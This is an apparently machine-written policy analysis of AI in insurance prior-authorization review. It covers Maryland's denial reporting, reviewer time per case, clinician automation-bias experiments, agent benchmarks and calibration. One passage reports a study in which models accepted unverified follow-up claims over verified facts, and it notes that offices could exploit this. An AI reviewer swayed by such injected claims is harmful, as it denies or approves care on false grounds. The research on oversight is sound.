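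The system's rules settled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys. It deferred the other 1,393, of which 1,043 were too uncertain and 350 had conflicting rules. An auditor could therefore review 113 rules instead of 21,574 decisions. In a trial audit, a language model compared the rules with medical literature and recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight rules concerned kidneys with a recent injury. Surgeons had often turned these kidneys down, although newer studies suggest that many work well.

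Insurers that train models on their past decisions have a similar problem, because some of those decisions were wrongful denials. A panel of doctors could find a bad rule once and fix it for every later patient. But Pollack and colleagues present their audit as a proof of concept, and no physician has confirmed its recommendations. The system's confidence was also an imperfect guide. Its decisions matched what had happened 85% of the time when both models were confident and agreed, but only 57% or 61% of the time when just one was confident, depending on which. Deferring those kidneys too would probably have been safer.

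An audit of the rules also can't reveal a mistake in reading the file. The six-week rule was reasonable, and only someone who checked the man's case would have found the unread pages.

### Maryland's reports on rising denials

A pattern trigger looks for problems that no single case reveals. Maryland has one of the most developed. Every quarter, its insurers must report their denials by type of service, the outcomes of appeals, and whether "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" played a part in each denial. They must also list the five zip codes with the most denials relative to claims. The question about AI has applied since October 2025. Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025) traces it to HB 820, the state's 2025 law on AI, although Silverboard and colleagues credit it to a 2026 law, HB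 1563.

The trigger is a rise in denials for a type of service of at least 10% in a calendar year or 25% in three years. The insurer must then describe any changes in its review practices that contributed, other known reasons, and what it did to find the cause. For example, if an insurer raised its threshold for automatic approval in March and denials rose by this much as a result, it would have to describe that change.

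The rule counts denials, not the denial rate, so an insurer that gains many members may have to explain a rise that only reflects its growth. An insurer whose denials grow by 7.7% every year stays just below both limits, yet its denials double in ten years. An insurer that has always denied too much never triggers the rule.

The answer about AI may not be very informative either. Two insurers could use the same software to score every request, yet one could answer "yes" for all denials and the other "no" because a physician made the final decision. Regulators need a common definition before they can compare the insurers' answers.

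Maryland General Assembly's *Emergency Room Services and Post–Acute Care* (2026), in force since June 1, strengthens the response to a trigger by letting the insurance commissioner examine an insurer that has issued "a pattern" of denials for emergency department care. The insurer must hand over all related documents, including those held by an outside review company. The commissioner can also send the denials to an independent reviewer at the insurer's expense, which makes it possible to find out whether they were wrong.

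The law doesn't define "pattern", and the power it grants to order independent reviews covers only emergency care. For other services, the commissioner can still open an examination based on the quarterly reports. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Summary of Insurance Laws Enacted in 2026* (2026) describes the new section as clarifying the commissioner's authority to examine insurers, so the section may change less than it appears to.

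The original bill would have prohibited insurers from refusing to pay for emergency room care solely because the patient turned out not to have an emergency. AHIP, a trade group, argued in *HB 1563, Denial of Coverage of Emergency Room Services* (2026) that the ban would raise costs and duplicate existing protections. Legislators replaced the ban with the examination power.

Hospitals want the reports to cover more. In September, the Maryland Hospital Association (MHA, 2026) asked a state workgroup to collect insurers' reasons for reversing denials, such as new information or a second look at the same evidence. This would be a useful addition if the reasons were accurate, unlike the one the man's insurer recorded.

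### Minutes per case

Every escalation trigger depends on how well the clinician reviews the case. Suppose an insurer's nurses and software propose 2,000 denials a month, and 600 of them are wrong. If the physicians who review them catch 30% of the errors, they reverse 180 denials, and the other 420 patients are wrongly refused care even though the insurer could truthfully say that a physician had reviewed every case.

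In this example, reviewers would reverse 9% of recommendations, while perfect reviewers would have reversed 30%. The 9% override rate looks respectable, and nobody could detect the shortfall from it alone. To detect it, the insurer would need a second group of physicians to decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the first result.

Time is one likely reason for a low catch rate. The average time available is

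minutes per case = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ cases

A physician who reviews cases for seven hours a day, 20 days a month, has 8,400 minutes a month. If one physician handled all 2,000 proposed denials, each would get 4.2 minutes, or about seven seconds a page for the man's 34-page fax. That is close to the pace of 15 cases an hour that a former eviCore doctor described to ProPublica, and lawsuits against insurers allege far shorter reviews. Selvaraj and colleagues write that clinical review can take "tens of minutes per case" and that records often run to hundreds of pages. Five physicians would have 21 minutes per case.

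The four additional physicians would cost $84,000 a month at $150 an hour. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 30% to 70%, they would prevent another 240 wrong denials, at a cost of $350 per denial prevented. That might seem expensive for an MRI but would be well worth it for cancer treatment, so an insurer could start by giving more time to the cases with the highest stakes.

Adding triggers without adding staff can make review worse. If new triggers raised the caseload from 2,000 to 3,000, one physician would have 2.8 minutes per case. Quick reviews also distort the threshold, because a four-minute review costs only $10 and the simple formula then gives 0.99 instead of 0.95. The higher threshold sends even more requests to hurried reviewers. Mello and colleagues report a similar fear, that AI could "supercharge a flawed process" by making reviews cheaper.

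### Human review in name only

The reviews that the law requires may be too superficial to prevent wrongful denials, a problem Mello and colleagues call a "toothless human-in-the-loop". Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, a summary of the team's research, adds that reviewers may lack the "time, expertise, and incentives" to check a machine's recommendation. Some critics also worry that insurers press reviewers to follow the software to cut costs.

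The referral itself may influence the reviewer. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. An insurer's nurse who knows that the software approves the easy requests may likewise be suspicious of every referred request.

The attestation that Mello and colleagues propose would keep reviewers from seeing the software's assessment. In complex cases, it would rule out both AI recommendations to deny and AI-generated summaries, so insurers could use AI only to approve straightforward requests.

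Removing the recommendation has almost no drawback, because a physician can read a file just as quickly without it. Whether to remove the summary is harder to decide, because a 300-page record takes two and a half hours to read at 30 seconds a page. A physician with 21 minutes would have to skim it or depend on a nurse's summary, which can also omit a weak ankle on page 14. If the insurer didn't provide more time, its reviewers might see less of the evidence than they do now.

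A compromise would be to replace the summary with a search tool and an index. For each criterion, the index would list every page that might be relevant and any pages the software couldn't read. The reviewing physician would still have to open the pages and reach a conclusion. The index could leave something out too, but the physician would at least be reading the treating doctor's own words. If the audit trail recorded the physician's screen, a regulator could check whether the insurer's attestation was true.

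The efficiency argument for AI is stronger for approvals. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy, so software could clear many requests and leave reviewers more time for the rest. Suppose five physicians review 10,000 requests a month, spending 4.2 minutes on each. If software safely approves 8,000 of them, the physicians have 21 minutes for each of the remaining 2,000. That would give them time for much of the careful review that Mello and colleagues want. But if the insurer cuts its staff to one physician, each remaining request gets 4.2 minutes again. Regulators could use the staffing question in the NAIC's draft questionnaire to find out whether an insurer kept its reviewers or cut them.

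## Experiments on human reviewers and explanations

Most state laws on automated denials assume that a clinician who reviews a case will notice the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most participants were doctors making diagnoses or volunteers doing simple prediction tasks. None of the experiments described here tested reviewers deciding prior authorization requests, so any conclusion about those reviewers is an extrapolation.

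### Two early warnings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the system was fictitious. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

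| Radiologists | Correct grades after a correct suggestion | Correct grades after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm, because the radiologists saw a suggestion every time and correct ones may have raised the scores in the first column. Nobody knows how well they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this research, adds that real screening software makes far fewer errors and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

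Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied how people respond when they can correct an algorithm. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American teenagers had scored on a math test. They could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Participants who had to submit the advice unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, and the share was seven percentage points higher among those who could adjust it.

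Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change advice that was far off than advice that was nearly right, and when they did change the worst advice, they tended to make smaller changes.

The participants had only a short profile of each teenager and got no feedback, so they had little chance of telling good advice from bad. An insurance reviewer who reads only a software summary is in much the same position. The greater willingness to use the model is also a concern, because a law that requires human review could make people more comfortable with automated decisions without improving the decisions.

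### Doctors and language models

Later trials gave doctors advice from language models, whose fluent writing may make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

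The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied when doctors change their minds. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own.

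With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

The numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive, so some may already have been unsure of their answers. The pattern is still worrying for insurance. If a recommendation to deny an MRI cites page 6 of the fax and the exact rule the patient failed, it will look well supported even if the software never read page 28.

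Doctors can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that those physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the rest and 92% for GPT-4 alone. More recent results are somewhat better. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from that year in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the results varied widely and there was still a substantial risk of publication bias.

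The experiments with planted errors measure what doctors do when the advice is wrong, so they remain relevant even though today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and presumably give bad advice less often.

### Advice that is hard to check

AI assistance has worked best where people can check it quickly. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps when it directs attention to a specific spot that a clinician can inspect quickly. Checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits a finding from a review of AI in medical education. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that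 people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, tested how hiding part of the evidence affects people's reliance on an algorithm. They showed people pairs of photographs, each with a random verdict of "same person" or "different people" that was presented as an algorithm's. The verdicts had more than twice as much influence on people's ratings when a mask covered the lower half of one face. Participants made more mistakes on the masked pairs but were no less confident.

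A summary that leaves out the treating doctor's notes could affect an insurance reviewer in a similar way. The reviewer would have less information for checking the software's conclusion but might feel no less sure.

Software can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. The median share of cancers they caught, among those the AI missed, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. The researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors, so the figures do not describe ordinary screening.

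This is the closest parallel to the man whose therapy note was on an unreadable page. A reviewer has to be fairly suspicious to search a file for something the software has marked as missing.

### Whether explanations expose errors

Reviewers who can see why the software recommended a denial might notice when the reason is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

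Some AI predictions came from a reasonable model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap that colored the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model most.

| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without a heatmap | Change with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
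| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density. Many clinicians still followed the model. The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat but clearly did not solve the problem.

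Written explanations might work better than heatmaps, which are hard to interpret. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of advice from GPT-4. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw step-by-step reasoning. A control group had no AI.

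The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, at 12.2 points above the control group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists detect GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice are less encouraging. The ranges below cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
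|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. They rejected wrong advice much more often with it than with the list, but no more often than with a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), so those radiologists received better advice. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, it had no significant effect.

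Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that explanations do little to make people skeptical. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians estimated patients' chances of survival before and after seeing software's estimate. Their estimates typically moved 35% of the way toward the software's figure without an explanation and 31% with one. *AI Consilium* cites a 2023 study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some explanations contained errors.

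The information shown alongside an explanation may matter more than the explanation itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people checking factual statements. People shown the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning relied on it too much when it was wrong. Those shown only the evidence, or opposing arguments for two verdicts, did no worse in those cases than people without help.

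This supports giving an insurance reviewer an index of relevant pages without a recommendation or a draft reason for denial. It also suggests that insurers should not treat a fuller explanation on the reviewer's screen as a safeguard. A letter to the patient is different because the patient knows whether he went to physical therapy and has a strong reason to check for mistakes.

### Tests of remedies

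Having reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the software's is an appealing remedy, but not a sufficient one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes forming a hypothesis first as part of well-calibrated reliance, and *ReviseMate* (2025), a paper on software for researchers, calls this kind of measure promising in its summary of earlier work. But the physicians who used CORA had all recorded their own answers first, and they gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Since every physician followed the same procedure, the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

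Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the software's advice may also benefit less from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them early but did little once doctors had formed a hypothesis. For denials this loss seems acceptable, because if software has already approved the easy requests, the reviewer's main job is to catch its mistakes in the rest.

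Warnings about uncertainty have had mixed results. Barragan and colleagues told the 497 participants in their second experiment that the face-matching algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. Knowing that it could be wrong reduced the extra influence it had when faces were masked. In the fact-checking experiment, however, people who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence relied on it too much, even though the analysis covered only statements on which the AI was at most 62% confident.

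The best evidence for a remedy comes from a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

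The physicians saw both measures together, so the trial can't show which one helped. My guess is the traffic light, since it marked which recommendations to doubt.

An independent rating may also work better than a model's own statement of confidence, which would explain the conflict with the fact-checking result. For an insurer, the weakness is that all the models might read the same incomplete file. If none of them could read the man's therapy note, three models would probably approve the denial.

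The evidence for training is weaker. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though all the physicians had taken the 20-hour course. But as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. General medical training also seems to matter. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that training level had a strong protective effect in breast imaging, though the study included only 20 residents.

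Insurers could also use planted errors to check reviewers routinely. They could add old files with a known correct answer and a wrong recommendation to a reviewer's queue, and block any resulting decision from being sent to a patient. If a reviewer caught 15 of 50 errors, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. Unlike an override rate, this would measure the quality of review directly. The experiments above used planted errors only to measure automation bias, so they do not show whether such checks would make reviewers more careful.

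Reviewers probably need more time to review well, but more time does not guarantee a good review. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, an average of 12.5 minutes each, about three times as long as a former eviCore doctor described having. Those who received planted errors still scored lower than those who did not. But their cases were short written descriptions, and extra time should help more when a reviewer has to find the decisive fact in a 300-page record. None of these experiments randomly varied review time.

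### Clearer reasons and appeals

These experiments tested the reasons shown to professionals, not the letters patients receive, so they can't show whether a clearer denial letter leads to more appeals or more successful ones.

To test whether a more specific denial letter leads more patients to appeal, an insurer could randomly send patients either its usual letter or one that lists the missing evidence and what would change the decision. If 10% of patients normally appealed, it would need about 3,800 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. A large insurer could send that many quickly.

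The number of appeals would be a poor measure by itself. A clear letter might encourage a patient who has the missing therapy note to appeal and discourage one who now understands that the plan excludes the treatment. Both would be good results, but they could cancel out in the total. The trial should also count the patients who eventually get care they qualified for, including those whose doctor sends the missing document without a formal appeal.

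### From diagnosis to insurance review

Insurance review differs from these experiments in ways that could make reviewers either better or worse at catching errors. They may do better because checking a file against written criteria is easier than diagnosing a rare disease. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a similar task, in which people checked court filings against a list of requirements. With AI help, they caught most of the wrong recommendations but relied on some, and the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses from wrong advice.

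People also seem more independent in some real jobs than in laboratories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where a technical glitch had made some risk scores wrong. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Unlike a reviewer with only a summary, they could see case information that had not gone into the faulty score.

In a 2026 trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They found no detectable difference between notes from doctors with and without its help. Those doctors were treating the patients themselves, while an insurance reviewer normally doesn't meet the patient.

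Frequent disagreement with software doesn't prove good judgment, either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study it covers, only some judges outperformed the algorithm. If an insurer's reviewers often override its software, many of those overrides could likewise be wrong.

The reasons for pessimism concern working conditions. The registration of the 2025 trial in Pakistan, as published by MedPath, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives that favor efficiency as factors that can worsen automation bias. An insurance reviewer may face all three. In the survival study, the physicians' median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last. That session lasted about three hours, while a reviewer with an hourly target works through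 cases all day.

Incentives may be the biggest difference between these experiments and insurance review. Sele and Chugunova paid participants more for accurate predictions, and the doctors in the diagnostic trials had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. An insurer saves money on a wrongful denial unless the patient appeals, and Mello and colleagues warn that AI could entrench existing incentives to deny or delay care. Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that oversight rules should anticipate reviewers who lack competence or have bad incentives. The experiments mostly address competence. A different remedy, such as an outside check, is needed when a reviewer notices an error but has a reason to let it stand.

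A reviewer may also never learn that a denial was wrong if nobody appeals. Relying on software might weaken reviewers' skills over time. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centers in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study had no control group, so other changes could explain the fall. However, an hour-long experiment could not detect such an effect.

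Removing the software would not remove every source of bias. In one experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* found that clinicians gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from another clinician. A physician who sees a nurse's recommendation to deny may still be influenced by it, so an insurer that wants independent judgment should hide both the nurse's recommendation and the software's output from the physician.

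Researchers have already run studies with people who do closely related work. *Use of a Decision Support Tool on Prognosis of Work Ability* used six case descriptions to test a prediction tool with insurance physicians, who assess disability claims. In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, Taiwan's public insurer enrolled 58 physicians who regularly reviewed claims and gave each about 25 to 30 old claims to review again. That study was about anonymity and did not involve AI.

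An American trial could use the same method with old prior authorization requests that a panel of doctors had already decided. Researchers could randomly vary whether reviewers saw a recommendation, how long they had and whether they faced an hourly target. If 58 reviewers each decided 28 files, the trial would produce 1,624 decisions, more than twice as many as Chanda and colleagues collected. Access would be the main obstacle, since insurers and their contractors employ the reviewers and hold the files.

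## Tests of AI systems that review requests

The software's error rate matters a great deal if reviewers overlook many of its mistakes. There is little public evidence about that rate. One company has published a test of its own product on real requests, and most other researchers have used invented patients or exam questions.

### Anterior's study of its own system

Anterior's software reads the medical record, applies the insurer's criteria and recommends approving the request or escalating it. Selvaraj and colleagues, who work at the company, compared its recommendations with the decisions of registered nurses, who had the same two options, on 7,166 real requests under 27 guidelines.

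| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
|---|---|---|
| **Software approved** | 2,901 | 230 |
| **Software escalated** | 203 | 3,832 |

The software disagreed with the nurses in 433 cases, or 6.0%. A nurse would have escalated 7.3% of the requests it approved. It also escalated 6.5% of the requests a nurse would have approved, and those patients would have waited for a review they did not need.

Selvaraj and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether errors are more common for some groups of patients than for others. They compared error rates instead of approval rates because groups can differ in how often they meet the criteria. They decided in advance that a difference of up to five percentage points would not matter in practice, and counted two groups as equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay within that range.

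| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

The results on race are inconclusive, as Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge. Only about 13% of the files mentioned the patient's race, and 164 patients were recorded as non-white. The interval in the table just fits within the band, but not once the analysis adjusts for the guideline and for sex, age or income. The study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a real five-point gap.

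Five points is also a generous allowance when the overall error rate is 6%. A group with an error rate of 10% could count as equivalent to one with 6%, even though its patients would have two-thirds more errors. The results for sex and age are much better than the band requires because they rule out a gap of even two points.

A bigger problem is that the error rate combines false approvals, which get patients the service, with unnecessary escalations, which delay it. Suppose the software wrongly escalated 5% of women's requests and wrongly approved 1%, but wrongly escalated 1% of men's and wrongly approved 5%. The comparison would show a 6% error rate for both groups. Anterior already has the data to report the two errors separately for each group.

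### Nurses as the standard

The study counts an error when the software disagrees with a nurse. If both missed the therapy note on page 28 of the man's fax, the study would count the result as a correct escalation. Nurses also disagree with one another, and it is hard to judge whether 6% is high or low without knowing how often they do.

The nurses reviewed the requests after the software had made its recommendations, but Selvaraj and colleagues do not state whether the nurses could see those recommendations. If they could, automation bias would have made the software look more accurate than it was. The study also ends with the nurse's decision, so it doesn't measure how many of the escalated requests a physician then denied, or how many of those denials were wrong.

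Anterior chose the cases, the version of the software and the five-point band, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Its openness about race is a good sign, but outsiders can't check the rest. A panel of independent doctors could decide a few hundred of the same requests without seeing the nurse's or the software's answers. The sample should include requests on which the nurse and the software agreed, since both could have made the same mistake.

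### AI agents in a simulated insurer

χ-Bench, the simulated insurer that Chen and colleagues built, tests AI agents on the whole job. In 25 of its 75 tasks, the agent works for the insurer and takes over a request at some stage between intake and the peer-to-peer call. It must compare the patient's chart with each criterion, cite the right section of the policy, reach the right outcome and send the right letter. Ordinary code checks the case record, a language model grades the reasoning, and the agent passes only if both checks succeed.

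The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, passed 41.3% of its attempts at the insurer's tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 32.0%. One healthcare worker passed four of the five tasks they tried, but this sample is too small for a firm comparison.

The best agent may have made the right decision in some of the other 59% of attempts, because a correct denial without a letter also counts as a failure. Across the whole benchmark, which includes work for doctors' offices and care managers, Chen and colleagues attributed 35% of failures to clinical reasoning. Often the agent had found the relevant evidence but misjudged whether it met the criterion. In another 23% of failures, the agent never took a required final step. Invented facts accounted for only 0.8%, so an insurer that checked its software only for "hallucinations" would miss nearly all of these failures.

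The agents did worst when a file was incomplete. Across all 30 combinations of model and agent software, they passed about 31% of attempts when the right outcome was approval, 17% when it was denial, and about 3% when it was pausing the case to ask for more information. Only five tasks called for a pause, but the result is worrying because an evidence trigger depends on recognizing incomplete files.

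Some agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.5 passed 48% of the insurer's tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 12% all three times. A patient's result could therefore depend on which run processed the request. When GPT-5.5 handled all 25 requests in one session, its pass rate fell from 32.0% to 2.7%. An insurer can avoid that problem by starting a new session for every request.

Current models would probably score higher, because several stronger ones have come out since these tests. Scores also depend on the setup. GPT-5.5's score on the insurer's tasks fell to 17.3% when Chen and colleagues removed the handbook that explained the workflow. On *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of 135 tasks for a doctor's office, some agents score above 90% with specific prompts, according to a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev. An insurer should therefore test the exact system it plans to use, with its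 own criteria and a sample of its own incomplete files.

### Letters that read well

Doctors' offices use language models to write the requests that insurers review. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three models write letters for 45 invented patients in five specialties. The models' average scores ranged from 11.7 to 12.0 out of 12 for clinical accuracy, argument and completeness. Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters.

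The letters were weaker on paperwork, often lacking billing codes, a request for a specific authorization period or an adequate follow-up plan. An insurer could return such a letter as incomplete even if its medical argument was strong, and a doctor's office that trusted the polished text might not notice what was missing.

The test was also fairly easy because each model received a tidy summary of the diagnosis, the drug and every earlier treatment, rather than having to search a long record. No insurer judged the letters, so the high scores do not show how many would have won approval.

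### Unverified claims and missing facts

A well-written letter can also claim things that the record does not support. *The Follow-Up Effect* (November 2026) tested language models as reviewers of requests in insurance, retail, banking and university administration. In 130 cases, the written criteria clearly called for a denial. The model received a sheet of verified facts and a customer's note labeled as unverified, and was told to decide on the verified facts alone. The researchers found that models can favor an unverified claim when the customer sends it separately.

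An insurer's software with the same weakness might accept a follow-up message saying "patient completed seven weeks of therapy" with no therapy record to support it. That would help a patient whose office was telling the truth, but it would also reward offices that learned to send such messages.

Models can also mistake a long file for a complete one. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a relevant fact to a medical case without changing whether the case could be decided. The models tended to treat more relevant information as a sign that it could be. The man's fax had 31 readable pages about his back pain, drugs and symptoms, so the file might have looked sufficient even though the decisive page was missing.

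*AutoOnboarder* (2026) tests agents that fill in authorization requests for genetic sequencing. Some of the simulated patient records contain errors that the agents can't repair. In those cases, an agent is supposed to stop and report the problem, and a second model checks whether it identified the problem correctly. Insurers could copy this design by planting files with unreadable pages or conflicting dates among their ordinary requests and counting how often their software stops for the right reason.

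Relying on the software's own rating of its evidence would be unwise. In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026), an AI system rated the quality of its information at 0.88 out of 1, even though its library contained no rule from the insurer on prior authorization for the services in question.

### Measuring calibration

A confidence trigger works only if the software's scores carry real information about its mistakes. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, and in each group they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

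ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose software gives 600 requests a confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right. It gives another 400 a confidence of 70% and gets 60% right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest error, at 0.06, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5, for example, ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. The average error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, which is one more reason to check each service separately.

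A software update can also make a threshold unreliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on general questions, and the worst calibrated was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. The insurer should measure calibration again whenever the model changes.

A confidence score can have a very low ECE and still not be useful. Anterior's software agreed with the nurses 94% of the time. If it had attached a confidence of 94% to every request, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could have separated the 433 disagreements from the rest. The system actually gives no calibrated scores, so an insurer could not base a confidence trigger on it. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows a similar problem in practice. A single adjustment removed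 most of the calibration error from two overconfident models, but accepting only the more confident answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

Missing information is a harder test. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in 500 medical questions with the option "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. In a separate test with the correct answer available, warnings that the case might be incomplete barely affected confidence. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% with no warning to 80% with the strongest one.

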